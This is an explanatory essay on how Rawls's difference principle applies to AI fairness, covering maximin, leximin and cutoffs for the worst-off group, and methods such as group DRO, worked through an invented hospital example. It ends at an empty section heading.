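# Who counts as the worst-off in AI fairness: subgroups, the least healthy and the poor

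## What does Rawls's difference principle ask, and what does it leave open?

The difference principle, which the American philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), limits the inequalities a society may allow. Some people may have more money or authority than others only if the arrangement that gives them more also does the most possible for the people who have least. Rawls called those people the "least advantaged", and many later writers call the same people the "worst-off".

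Researchers have applied Rawls's difference principle to AI fairness, the study of how automated systems treat different people and groups. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that because algorithms now help decide who gets bail, welfare, housing or a loan, principles of justice like Rawls's apply to them. On this view, people who build and use such systems should pay particular attention to the worst-off.

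A hospital's worst-off patients might be its poorest, its sickest, or whichever group its software serves worst. Each answer has serious defenders, and the hospital's answer can affect which software it chooses. Rawls's proposal and his argument for it help explain why.

### The two principles and their order

Rawls proposed two principles of justice. The first gives every person an equal claim to the same basic liberties, including the vote, freedom of speech and conscience, and freedom from arbitrary arrest. The second sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. Positions of advantage must be open to everyone under "fair equality of opportunity", so that people of similar ability have roughly similar prospects whatever family they come from. The other condition, the difference principle, is that the remaining inequalities must bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

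In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls ranked the basic liberties first, fair opportunity second and the difference principle third, so a government cannot justify taking away people's votes by making them richer. Westerstrand's *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024) turned the principles into guidelines for AI and kept this ranking. Under these, organisations should not use AI for mass surveillance even if the least advantaged would gain from it. A fairness rule that borrows only the difference principle omits the requirements of liberty and fair opportunity.

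Rawls meant both principles for what he called the basic structure, a society's main institutions: its constitution, its economy and property law, and the family. He chose these because they shape people's lives from birth and give some a better start than others. A hospital's software is not obviously part of the basic structure, and people who borrow the difference principle disagree about how much that matters.

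To find out who has least, Rawls compared primary goods, the things a person needs whatever he or she wants from life. He did not compare happiness, because people disagree about what makes a life go well. The goods he measured were rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect, meaning the public conditions under which people can feel that others respect them and that their plans are worth pursuing. He called health and intelligence "natural" primary goods, which institutions influence but don't directly control, and left them out of the measure. In practice he identified the least advantaged mostly by income and wealth, assuming that authority and responsibility tend to go with them.

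In an invented example, a society of labourers and business owners, equal in number, must choose among three tax systems. Under full equality everyone earns 10,000 a year. Under moderate taxes labourers earn 15,000 and owners 30,000, because owners now have a reason to take risks and hire people. Under low taxes labourers earn 14,000 and owners 60,000. The difference principle favours moderate taxes, because the labourers, who are the worse-off group, earn the most under them. Full equality would leave labourers 5,000 poorer. Low taxes would raise the average income from 22,500 to 37,000, but labourers would lose 1,000 each, and for Rawls no gain to the owners makes up for that.

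Scholars still dispute how much the rule requires. Freeman (2024) argued in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana* that a society may decide how much inequality to accept, provided that the least advantaged do as well as they can at that level. The two legal scholars he was answering hold that a society must make the least advantaged as well off as possible. On Freeman's reading, the invented society could also choose a system that pays labourers 13,000 and owners 20,000, if no other system paid labourers more while paying owners 20,000. A hospital that seeks the highest possible score for its worst-off patients follows the more demanding reading.

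### The original position and the case for caution

Rawls defended his principles with a thought experiment in which people must agree on the basic rules of their society before they know who they will be in it. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents or values. Rawls called this situation the original position and their lack of knowledge the veil of ignorance. He held that whatever they all agree on is fair, because nobody behind the veil can design the rules to suit themselves. Each of them wants a large share of primary goods and does not mind if others have more.

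The main rival to Rawls's principles is the principle of average utility, under which a society should make average wellbeing as high as possible. Rawls suggested that people behind the veil would compare the two by a cautious rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. *A Theory of Justice* illustrates the rule with three gambles whose results depend on circumstances the gambler cannot control. The first brings a loss of $700 or a gain of $800 or $1,200. The second brings a loss of $800 or a gain of $700 or $1,400. The third brings a gain of $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third because it guarantees at least $500, though someone who felt sure of the luckiest circumstances would choose the second for its $1,400.

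Rawls did not think maximin a sensible rule for most decisions. He gave three reasons why it suits the original position:

- People behind the veil have no way to estimate their chances of ending up in one place or another, so they cannot work out an average worth trusting.
- They care little about what they might gain above the minimum that his principles guarantee.
- The alternatives might leave them with something they could hardly accept, such as a serious loss of liberty for the sake of other people's prosperity.

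The economist John Harsanyi disagreed in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975), arguing that people in the original position should maximise expected utility. If they treat every place in society as equally likely, they will choose to maximise average utility. He also objected that maximin would force a society to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who is doing fairly well, including anyone in reasonably good health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives the usual reply that people behind the veil choose once, for good, with everything they care about at stake, so their caution resembles buying insurance.

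According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later came to hold that maximin alone cannot justify the difference principle. People behind the veil could instead choose a society that protects liberties and opportunities, guarantees a decent minimum income, and beyond that maximises average utility. The worst position in such a society is tolerable, so fear of disaster is no longer a reason to reject it. To defend the difference principle against this alternative, Rawls relied mainly on reciprocity, the idea that better-off people should not gain at the expense of worse-off people.

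The argument from caution applies even less well to software. A hospital choosing a program usually knows how many patients each group contains, so a patient behind the veil could calculate the odds of belonging to each. Gains above the minimum are not trivial either, because each additional patient helped matters a good deal. The danger of grave loss remains, at least where patients the program overlooks come to serious harm. Anyone who wants an algorithm to put the worst-off first probably needs a reason other than maximin behind the veil. Reciprocity or a direct concern for people with the heaviest burdens looks more promising.

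### Maximin, leximin and prioritarianism

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warned that maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty and maximin as a standard of fair distribution are "two very different things". From here on, maximin means the standard of distribution, which compares options only by their lowest position and chooses the one where that position is highest.

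If two options leave the lowest position equally high, leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest positions, then the third-lowest, and so on. Rawls called this version the "lexical" difference principle but doubted that real societies would ever need it.

Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough benefit to a better-off person can still outweigh it. Suppose a poorer person is at 10 and a richer person is at 20, and a government can raise either the poorer person by 1 or the richer person by 5. Maximin and leximin both favour raising the poorer person. A prioritarian who gives the poorer person's gains three times as much weight would help the richer person, because 3 is less than 5, while one who gives them six times as much weight would help the poorer person, because 6 is more than 5.

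The disagreement is sharpest when the worst-off stand to gain very little. Rawls considered the objection that, under his principle, the justice of a billion-dollar gain for the rich could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He replied that such cases do not arise for a whole society, because its institutions do not let anyone distribute benefits in every possible combination. But a hospital can face such a case when it chooses among finished programs, because it is limited to what the developers deliver, and one program may well help the worst-off group slightly while making everyone else much worse off.

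### A hospital with four groups

A model here is a computer program that has learned from past records to make predictions about new cases. Suppose a hospital runs a care programme for patients who are likely to fall seriously ill, and uses a model to decide who is offered a place.

The model can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a patient whom the model selects although he or she does not need the programme, so that a place goes to waste. A false negative is a patient who needs the programme and whom the model passes over. Sensitivity is the share of patients in need whom the model correctly finds:

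sensitivity = patients in need whom the model finds ÷ all patients in need

At a sensitivity of 0.55, the model finds 55 of every 100 patients in need and misses 45. Sensitivity alone is a poor guide to quality, since a model that selected every patient in the hospital would have a sensitivity of 1 but produce many false positives. For simplicity, we assume that all the models below produce the same number of false positives.

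Fairness researchers compare scores like these across groups. They often define the groups by protected attributes, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. People who share a combination of attributes, such as Black women over 65, form an intersectional subgroup.

The hospital and all its figures are invented. Its patients fall into four groups that do not overlap, although in a real hospital many of the poorest patients would also be among the sickest. Income is in thousands a year, and "healthy years" are the years of good health a group member can expect over a lifetime. The hospital can replace its current model with one of three others.

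| Group | Income | Healthy years | Sensitivity now | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 14 | 62 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Sickest | 35 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Small intersectional subgroup | 30 | 66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Everyone else | 55 | 72 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The hospital's managers could sincerely claim to put the worst-off first with any of the three models. If they give priority to the poorest patients, they pick Model 1, which has a sensitivity of 0.88 for that group, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the other two. If they give priority to the sickest patients, they pick Model 2, which has a sensitivity of 0.86 for that group, compared with 0.78 and 0.77. If they want the lowest sensitivity for any group to be as high as possible, they pick Model 3, whose lowest figure is 0.70, compared with 0.56 for both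 Model 1 and Model 2.

Model 3 raises the subgroup's figure by 15 points but lowers the figure for every other group by one or two, including the poorest and the sickest. Models 1 and 2 leave no group worse off than it is now. Without Model 3, maximin applied to sensitivity could not decide between the other two, because their lowest figures tie at 0.56. Leximin would choose Model 2, whose second-lowest figure is 0.80, against 0.78 for Model 1. A prioritarian could not decide from the table alone, and would also need to know how many patients each figure covers and how much each of them benefits from a place in the programme.

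### Currency, population and size

These verdicts differ because the managers have made different choices about what "worst-off" means, and there are at least three such choices to make.

One open question is the currency, meaning what to compare when deciding who is worse off. Income and healthy years describe how a person's life is going, while sensitivity describes how well one program works for that person. The worst-off group can differ depending on the measure, as it does here. The subgroup that the current model serves worst is neither the poorest nor the sickest, and its members can expect more healthy years than either the low-income patients or the sickest patients. The currency also need not be the good that the hospital distributes. A manager who picks Model 1 ranks patients by income but gives them medical care, and would have to explain why being poor strengthens a claim to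 care and not just a claim to money.

The managers also have to choose which population to consider. The table includes only the hospital's existing patients, so it omits anyone too poor or too isolated to register there. At a private clinic where the least wealthy clients earn 100,000 a year, a manager who used only the clinic's own records would still give those clients priority as the "poorest group".

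The size of the groups also matters. Suppose that 100 patients in the small subgroup need the programme, and 900 in the group labelled "everyone else". If the hospital had never separated them, it would see one group of 1,000 with a current sensitivity of 0.82, and nothing would look wrong. The lowest sensitivity among the three remaining groups would then be 0.78 under Model 1, 0.80 under Model 2 and 0.77 under Model 3. A manager who still wanted to maximise the lowest figure would now pick Model 2, and Model 3 would drop from first place to last, although no patient's treatment had changed. Rawls faced a version of this problem when he tried to define the least advantaged by income, and he conceded that any procedure would be "somewhat ad hoc".

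## How many people belong to the worst-off group?

Rawls meant the least advantaged to be a group, however rough its boundary. In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that people behind the veil of ignorance would not have in mind "literally the worst off individual", and he called the difference principle a "limited aggregative principle". The principle adds up or averages gains and losses within the worst-off group, so one member's gain can make up for another's loss. Rawls allowed no such trade between the group and everyone else.

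Economists have often treated Rawls's difference principle as leximin applied to individuals, which gives the single poorest person in a country priority over everyone else. The economist Bertil Tungodden argued in *The distribution problem and Rawlsian reasoning* that this is a misinterpretation, and that Rawls's view is more plausible when a group has priority. That requires deciding where the group ends, which Rawls called "the serious difficulty".

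### Rawls's rough tests

Rawls wanted to compare only a few groups. He pointed out that farmers can be divided indefinitely, into dairy farmers, wheat farmers, farmers with large tracts of land and so on, and that no manageable theory could weigh a separate claim from each group. He therefore compared broad classes, using a "representative" member of each. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), a paper on algorithmic fairness, notes that all his illustrations use the average expectations of social classes.

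Rawls offered two tests for who belongs to the lowest class, and he thought either would do. One counts everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. The other counts everyone with no more income and wealth than the average unskilled worker. In the 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, he loosened the second test to "approximately" what unskilled workers have.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose the median income is 40,000 and unskilled workers earn 24,000 on average. The first test sets the cutoff at 20,000 and the second at 24,000. Suppose also that a reform gives 1,000 to everyone who earns between 20,000 and 24,000, and takes 100 from everyone who earns less than 20,000. The reform hurts the least advantaged under the first test but helps them under the second if the two income bands hold equal numbers of people, because the group's average income then rises by 450.

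### Whoever is lowest

When Rawls restated his theory three decades later, he added that "the least advantaged" is not a rigid designator. The philosopher Saul Kripke coined that term for an expression, such as "Marie Curie", that refers to the same individual in every possible situation. "The least advantaged" can refer to different people, just as "the tallest person in the room" refers to someone new when a taller person walks in. *Least-advantaged position* (Mandle and Reidy, 2015) explains that on Rawls's view people have a claim because of the place they occupy, not because of who they are or because anyone pities them.

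Rawls illustrated the point with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about three possible constitutions for India in 1800. Under the first, Indians and British people each have 100 units of primary goods. Under the second, Indians have 120 and the British 110. Under the third, Indians have 115 and the British 140. The difference principle selects the third because its lowest group has 115, compared with 110 under the second and 100 under the first. The Indians are the lowest group under the third, but they would have had more under the second. Rawls replied that the British would then have been lowest, with less than the Indians have under the third. The principle compares the lowest positions, whoever fills them. He also thought the example unrealistic, because a society that already secured equal liberties and fair opportunity would have rich and poor people of both nationalities.

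This matters for fairness work on software, which often starts from a named group. In the invented hospital, Model 3 raised sensitivity for the small subgroup from 0.55 to 0.70 and left every other group above 0.70. Suppose a developer now offers Model 4, which reaches 0.80 for the subgroup but drops to 0.68 for the sickest patients. Managers who have promised to do their best for the subgroup will choose Model 4. Rawls's reading gives the subgroup priority only while it is the worst-off group, so managers who follow that reading will keep Model 3, because its lowest sensitivity is 0.70 and Model 4's is 0.68.

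Rawls did count named groups in one kind of case. If a society gives men greater basic rights than women, he held, the inequality is justified only if it benefits women and is acceptable from their point of view. He said the same of race. He expected such inequalities to pass this test seldom, if ever, so he thought a just society would have little need to consider these groups separately. Someone who thinks existing societies still deny people equal rights or opportunities because of their sex or race has a Rawlsian reason to look at those groups directly.

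### Cutoffs and the return of leximin

Tungodden and the philosopher Peter Vallentyne later asked, in *Who are the least advantaged?* (2006), whether any principled boundary would give Rawls the limited trade-offs he wanted. They described each option by the benefits each person gets, so (1, 2, 12) is a society of three people who have 1, 2 and 12 units. The units could measure income, health or anything else that allows comparison.

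A cutoff function assigns a number to each distribution, and the least advantaged are everyone with less than that number. The cutoff can be absolute, like the minimum needed for a decent life, or relative, like half the average. "The poorest 20 per cent" does not qualify as a cutoff. If five people have 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the poorest fifth is one person, but a second person has just as little. Tungodden and Vallentyne accepted that percentages may be useful in practice, but thought them unsound in theory because they treat equals differently.

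Next they stated a deliberately weak version of Rawls's rule, the core difference principle. It applies to everyone who falls below the cutoff in at least one of the two distributions being compared. If none of them has less in the first distribution than in the second, and at least one has more, the first is more just, whatever happens to everyone else. If some of them gain and others lose, the principle does not rank the two distributions, so it does not yet rule out trade-offs within the group.

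With an absolute cutoff, one distribution can still be more just than another even though its poorest member has less. If the cutoff is 10, we count each person's benefits only up to 10 and add them. The total is 21 for (1, 10, 10) and 20 for (2, 9, 9), so the first is more just. But most people who use the difference principle want a relative cutoff, which rises as a society gets richer.

Suppose the cutoff is the average. In (1, 2, 12) the average is 5, and counting each person's wealth only up to 5 gives 1 + 2 + 5 = 8. In (1, 3, 5) the average is 3, and the total is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. By these sums, (1, 2, 12) is better. But the core difference principle ranks (1, 3, 5) higher, because only the first two people are ever below the average, and the first has 1 either way while the second has 3 instead of 2. The sums give the wrong ranking because the richest person's wealth raises the average,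 so more of that wealth is counted.

A more sophisticated way of adding up doesn't help much. Tungodden and Vallentyne proved that if the cutoff is a percentage of the mean or median, up to 100 per cent, a distribution cannot be more just than one whose poorest member has more, provided the poorest person in each falls below the cutoff. The proof relies only on the core difference principle, some mild conditions on the cutoff, and the assumption that "more just than" never forms a cycle.

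Numbers make the proof easier to follow. Keep the average as the cutoff, and suppose someone wants to rank (1, 5, 10) above (2, 2, 10), on the grounds that the second person gains 3 and the first loses only 1. Both people are below the average in both distributions, so this looks like just the sort of trade Rawls had in mind. Now put two other distributions between them:

1. (2, 2, 10) is more just than (1.5, 1.9, 1.9), because everyone has more.
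2. (1.5, 1.9, 1.9) is more just than (1.2, 11, 11), because only the first person is below the average in either, and that person has 1.5 instead of 1.2.
3. (1.2, 11, 11) is more just than (1, 5, 10), because everyone has more.

Ranking (1, 5, 10) above (2, 2, 10) would close the circle, so the trade is ruled out.

The problem arises in step 2, where two people lose 9.1 each so that one can gain 0.3. The core difference principle requires this because that one person makes up the whole worst-off group. With a cutoff based on the mean or median, the group never includes the best-off when there is any inequality, so we can always construct a case with one person at the bottom and everyone else level at the top. Consistency then extends that person's absolute priority to every other comparison. Rawls's half-median test is a cutoff of this kind, so it can't depart far from the leximin reading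 he rejected.

Rawls's test can also leave a society with no least advantaged group. In (5, 6, 7), half the median is 3 and nobody falls below it, so there is nobody for the difference principle to benefit.

### A line just above the bottom

Tungodden and Vallentyne preferred to set the cutoff relative to the lowest position, for instance at 5 units above what the poorest person has. The group then always includes the poorest and anyone close to them, which could be everyone.

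This breaks the circle, because the cutoff in (1.5, 1.9, 1.9) is now 6.5 and all three people belong to the group. In step 2, two members lose so that a third can gain, and the core difference principle no longer ranks the two distributions. The trade between (1, 5, 10) and (2, 2, 10) is possible again. The first has a cutoff of 6 and a count of 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, and the second has a cutoff of 7 and a count of 2 + 2 + 7 = 11. So (1, 5, 10) is more just, though its poorest member has half as much. Tungodden and Vallentyne showed that this ranking is complete and consistent, and that it always counts a change as an improvement if it benefits someone and harms nobody.

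But the third person, who has 10 in both distributions, oddly adds 6 to one total and 7 to the other. Such differences can decide which distribution ranks higher. If each distribution's cutoff is 2 units above its own lowest position, (1, 3, 3, 4, 4) totals 13 and (2, 2, 2, 4, 4) totals 14, because the two people who have 4 in both count as 3 in the first and as 4 in the second. If both distributions share one cutoff, 2 units above the lowest position in either, the totals are 13 and 12 and the ranking reverses. Tungodden and Vallentyne found the shared cutoff more plausible.

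Unfortunately the shared cutoff can produce a circle of its own. They gave three distributions for six people:

| Comparison | Shared cutoff | Totals up to the cutoff | More just |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) | 3 | 16 and 15 | (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) |
| (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) and (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 4 | 18 and 17 | (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) |
| (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 3 | 17 and 16 | (2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3) |

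Each distribution is better than one of the others and worse than the other, so a government choosing among them would always have a reason to switch. This happens because the cutoff for (2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4) depends on the distribution it is compared with. The fourth unit held by each of its three richest members therefore counts in the second comparison but not in the first.

Leximin avoids such circles, but it also rules out trade-offs in which the poorest person loses a little so that others near the bottom gain a lot. Tungodden and Vallentyne tried to find a rule that uses a shared cutoff, avoids circles and sometimes allows these trade-offs, then tried to prove that no such rule exists. They did not succeed at either.

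### How many people can outweigh one?

A related result does not depend on cutoffs. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), Fleurbaey and Tungodden asked whether a trifling gain to enough well-off people can justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off. Most people would like to say no. Fleurbaey and Tungodden showed that, under some standard assumptions, anyone who says no must accept maximin, and therefore that a trifling gain to the worst-off can justify substantial sacrifices by any number of others.

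Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, tried to resolve this problem by asking what "enough people" means. If it means a fixed number, such as 100, it is incompatible with a protection for the poor under which a large gain to one poor person outweighs small losses to any number of rich people.

Sakamoto's argument can be illustrated with invented figures for six poor people and 3,600 rich people. First, each poor person in turn gains 10, and each time every rich person loses 1. The rule protecting the poor permits each step, and at the end the poor are up 10 and the rich are down 6. Next, one poor person loses 2 so that 100 rich people gain 5 each, which the rule about 100 people permits. This happens six times to each poor person, with a different 100 rich people each time, so each poor person loses 12 and each rich person gains 5. Overall, the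 poor are down 2 and the rich are down 1, so everyone is worse off even though the rules permitted every step.

If "enough people" means a fixed share of the population, say a fifth, nobody can keep finding new groups of gainers, however many people there are. Sakamoto showed that this version can be compatible with protecting the poor, and built a rule that combines the two. The rule adds up how far people fall below a poverty line and weighs the total against average wellbeing. But the weight has to change with the size of the population, so the rule might rank the same two options differently if every patient in a hospital had an exact double. That seems a real drawback, though perhaps a smaller one than maximin's.

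Simply giving worse-off people more weight according to their rank does not solve the problem in large populations. Sakamoto considered weights that fall by about 1 per cent with each step up the ranking. In a population of a million, such a rule can rank giving everyone 100 above giving one person 90, another 999 people 100, and the remaining 999,000 people 300. This happens because the weights are almost zero by the thousandth rank.

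### What a wide group can hide

These considerations might favor defining the worst-off group broadly, as Rawls did, and averaging over it. This allows sensible trade-offs, but they may leave some members of the group worse off.

In the hospital, Model 1 raised sensitivity for low-income patients from 0.80 to 0.88. Suppose 1,000 low-income patients need the care programme, and 100 of them live in remote villages and rarely see a doctor, so their records are sparse. The current model finds 62 of the villagers and 738 of the other 900 patients, 800 in total. Model 1 finds 52 of the villagers and 828 of the others, 880 in total. Sensitivity rises by eight percentage points for the whole group but falls by ten for the villagers, and a manager who reports only the group's average will miss that fall.

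Treating the villagers as their own group would reveal the loss, but the same reasoning applies to villagers over 80, then to those among them who live alone, and eventually to each patient as a group of one. How far to divide patients, and what to do when the numbers get too small to trust, are separate problems.

### When the lowest score is a single case

In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, a paper on search engines, Diaz (2024) argued that developers should look at the users a system serves worst as well as at the average user, and tested ways of doing so on past entries to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. One 2021 task had 63 entries covering 53 queries. A standard measure scores each entry on each query from 0 to 1, according to how well it ordered its top ten results. When Diaz judged each entry by its lowest score on any query, which reduces the worst-off group to a single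 query, 83 per cent of the entries tied.

Most systems score zero on at least one query. Systems sometimes fail on different queries, and on some queries they all fail. Adding more queries makes a zero more likely. Diaz also compared 21 recommendation systems on three datasets, each with between about 6,000 and 17,600 requests. On every dataset, all 21 tied on their lowest score, so a developer who cared only about the worst case would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

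Leximin separates systems much better because it breaks ties using higher scores. On another standard measure for the same 2021 task, it left no ties among the 63 entries, while the lowest score alone left 51 tied. But its decisions depend on a few scores near the bottom, which may reflect odd queries more than the quality of the system.

Diaz suggested a compromise that amounts to choosing the size of the worst-off group. It compares systems by the sum of their lowest *k* scores, moving up the ranking if they tie. When *k* is 1 this is leximin, and when *k* is the number of cases it is equivalent to comparing ordinary averages. Suppose one system scores 0.1 on each of three queries and another scores 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Leximin prefers the first, but with *k* at 2 the sums are 0.2 and 0.25, so the second wins. A developer can't determine which *k* to use from the scores alone.

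Diaz followed the common practice of reading the difference principle as maximin over individual cases, a reading Rawls rejected. The ties are a practical argument for Rawls's position because they show that a single lowest score is a poor way to choose between systems, though they don't show that the worst-served person matters less.

In the hospital, individual results are even less useful. Each patient in need is either found or missed, so all models that miss anyone have the same lowest result, and maximin ranks them equally. Leximin would pick the model that misses the fewest people, which is also the model with the best average. Diaz pointed out that leximin and the average agree whenever a result can take only two values. So if the managers want to put the worst-off first and judge by sensitivity, they must sort patients into groups before they compare scores. Methods that train a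 model to do better on its worst group also need the groups to be defined first, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of such work, warns that the worst group is hard to define when nobody has specified the criteria.

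## How do AI researchers pick the worst-off group in a dataset?

Researchers who apply the difference principle to a model usually group people by protected attributes in the data, such as sex or race, and replace primary goods with a measure of the model's performance, such as its accuracy. The worst-off are then the members of the group for which the model performs worst. A computer can find that group in seconds once someone has chosen the attributes and has data on the people concerned.

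Most training methods measure performance by loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the right answers. Ordinary training finds the model with the lowest average loss over all the records. If a group supplies 10 per cent of the records, its loss makes up only 10 per cent of that average, so a model can do badly on the group at little cost. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, looked instead for the model whose worst group does as well as possible:

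choose the model h that minimises the largest of L₁(h), L₂(h), …, L_K(h)

L₁(h) is the average loss of model h on group 1, and K is the number of groups. Researchers call this rule minimax because it minimises the maximum group loss. It is equivalent to maximin if a group's score is its loss with the sign reversed, since minimising the highest loss then maximises the lowest score.

### Raising the weight of the group that does worst

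Diana and colleagues find this model by repeating a few steps:

1. Give each group a weight equal to its share of the records.
2. Find the model with the lowest weighted loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's loss under that model.
4. Return to step 2 with the new weights.

The result is a mixture of all the models from step 2, and a random draw decides which of them handles each case.

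In an invented example, a hospital can use Model A or Model B. Nine in ten patients belong to a large group and the rest to a small one. Model A has an error rate of 0.10 for the large group and 0.40 for the small group, while Model B has 0.20 for both. We use the error rate as the loss and multiply each group's weight by e raised to twice its error rate. Each time we choose Model A, the large group's weight grows by a factor of 1.22 and the small group's by 2.23. The table shows the weights rescaled to add up to 1.

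| Round | Weight of large group | Weight of small group | Weighted error, Model A | Weighted error, Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 | A |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.20 | A |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | B |

Model B has the same error rate for both groups, so the ratio between the groups' weights stays the same and the method picks Model B in every later round. After 100 rounds, the mixture is 3% Model A and 97% Model B, and the small group's error rate is 0.206.

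This roughly doubles the large group's error rate and raises the overall rate from 0.13 to almost 0.20. Developers who find that increase too large can use a second procedure from the same paper, which sets a ceiling on every group's error rate and then minimises the overall rate. With a ceiling of 0.25, the hospital could use Model A for a quarter of its cases, and the overall rate would be about 0.18.

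Diana and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, the mixture gets as close as desired to the best possible result for the worst group. The proof assumes that step 2 always finds the best model for the current weights. That is realistic for simple methods such as linear regression, but most programs that sort people into categories rely on approximations. The result also has to hold for new patients, and a loss measured on only a few people is a poor predictor of the loss on others, so the size of the smallest group limits how far the result can be trusted.

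### When the records come with group labels

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied the same objective to large neural networks and called it group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. In one task, a network had to classify celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or dark. The groups were the four combinations of hair colour and sex, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. After a short period of ordinary training, a network classified 94.6 per cent of new photographs correctly, but only 25.0 per cent of those in its worst group. With group DRO, accuracy was 88.3 per cent in the worst group and 91.8 per cent on average.

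The gain disappeared when training ran to its usual end. Both methods then scored 41.1 per cent on the worst group, because the network had memorised the training photographs. Its loss was close to zero for every group, so Group DRO had no worst group left to give more weight to. The network's accuracy still differed between groups on new photographs, but training could not take those into account. Group DRO worked only when the researchers stopped training early or penalised the network for fitting the data too closely.

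Another task grouped images by type of bird and background, and the smallest group was waterbirds on land. Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 6.7 to 86.0 per cent. Low accuracy on these images does not mean that the birds are disadvantaged. The method finds the group on which a model performs worst, and treating the people in such a group as "worst-off" needs a separate justification.

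In *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explicitly draw on Rawls to define a "Rawls classifier", the model that minimizes the highest error rate of any group. A group consists of people who share both a protected attribute and a correct answer, such as women who would repay a loan. Shah and colleagues separated people by correct answer because the same decision benefits some people more than others. For example, an underprivileged applicant who would repay a loan gains more from it than one who would default.

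Researchers have proved that the worst-off group is never unique, unless the model gives everybody the same answer. At least two groups tie for the highest error rate, one whose members should get a yes and one whose members should get a no. For example, when a hospital lowers the bar for its care programme, it misses fewer ill patients but wrongly selects more healthy ones. If ill patients from one group had the highest error rate, the hospital could keep lowering the bar to help them until some group of healthy patients had an equally high rate.

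The Rawls classifier counts a healthy patient with an unnecessary place as no better off than an ill patient without one, and most doctors would disagree. But counting only the missed patients would favour a model that selects everybody. Somebody has to decide how many wasted places are as bad as one missed patient, and the difference principle does not determine that number.

More recent work picks the worst-off group repeatedly during training. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained models to detect glaucoma in 3,300 eye scans and three conditions in 82,282 chest X-rays. They grouped patients by age, by race and by sex, so each patient belonged to three groups. In each batch of 64 images, the training program found the group whose ill patients received the lowest average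 risk score and the group whose healthy patients received the highest. It added a penalty if the first group's ill patients scored too low, or the second group's healthy patients scored too high, compared with the rest of the batch.

Under this method, the worst-off group might be women in one batch and patients over 60 in the next. Only about 33 of the 64 patients in a batch of eye scans have glaucoma, so chance must often affect which group comes out worst.

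To compare models, Kurian and colleagues calculated a gap between groups. They divided the lowest group's rate of correct detections by the highest group's, did the same for false alarms, averaged the two ratios and subtracted the average from 1. A gap of 0 means all groups have the same rates. On the eye scans, their method cut the gap from 0.354 to 0.226. They measured overall quality by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy one. AUC fell by only 0.006 from 0.845.

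### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many organisations do not record race or income, and some may not lawfully do so. In 2018 Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a way to protect the worst-off without knowing who they are. Their method minimises the highest loss the model could have on any mix of people that differs from the training data by no more than a set amount. In practice, training concentrates on the records with the highest losses, whoever they belong to. Lahoti and colleagues (2020) used a second neural network, which learns what kinds of records the main model gets wrong and gives them more weight in training.

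Methods that give more weight to high-loss records do not depend on anyone choosing the right attributes in advance, but a record can have a high loss for reasons unrelated to disadvantage. If a doctor enters the wrong diagnosis, a model that predicts the right one will have a high loss on that record, and training will give the error more weight. Sagawa and colleagues preferred to name the groups, warning that guarding against a very wide range of possible populations can make a model too pessimistic, because some of them will never appear.

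Kurian and colleagues included JTT, a simple method of this kind, in their comparison. A developer trains a model, notes which cases it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on those cases. The training needs no group labels.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Gap, eye scans | Change in AUC | Gap, chest X-rays | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 0.354 | none | 0.254 | none |
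| Group DRO | Yes | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| JTT | No | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Kurian and colleagues | Yes | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

JTT narrowed the gap more than group DRO did, but it lost the most AUC on both datasets. Group labels seem worth having, at least in this comparison, though researchers who test their own method against older ones have an incentive to tune their own more carefully.

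### When preferences define the groups

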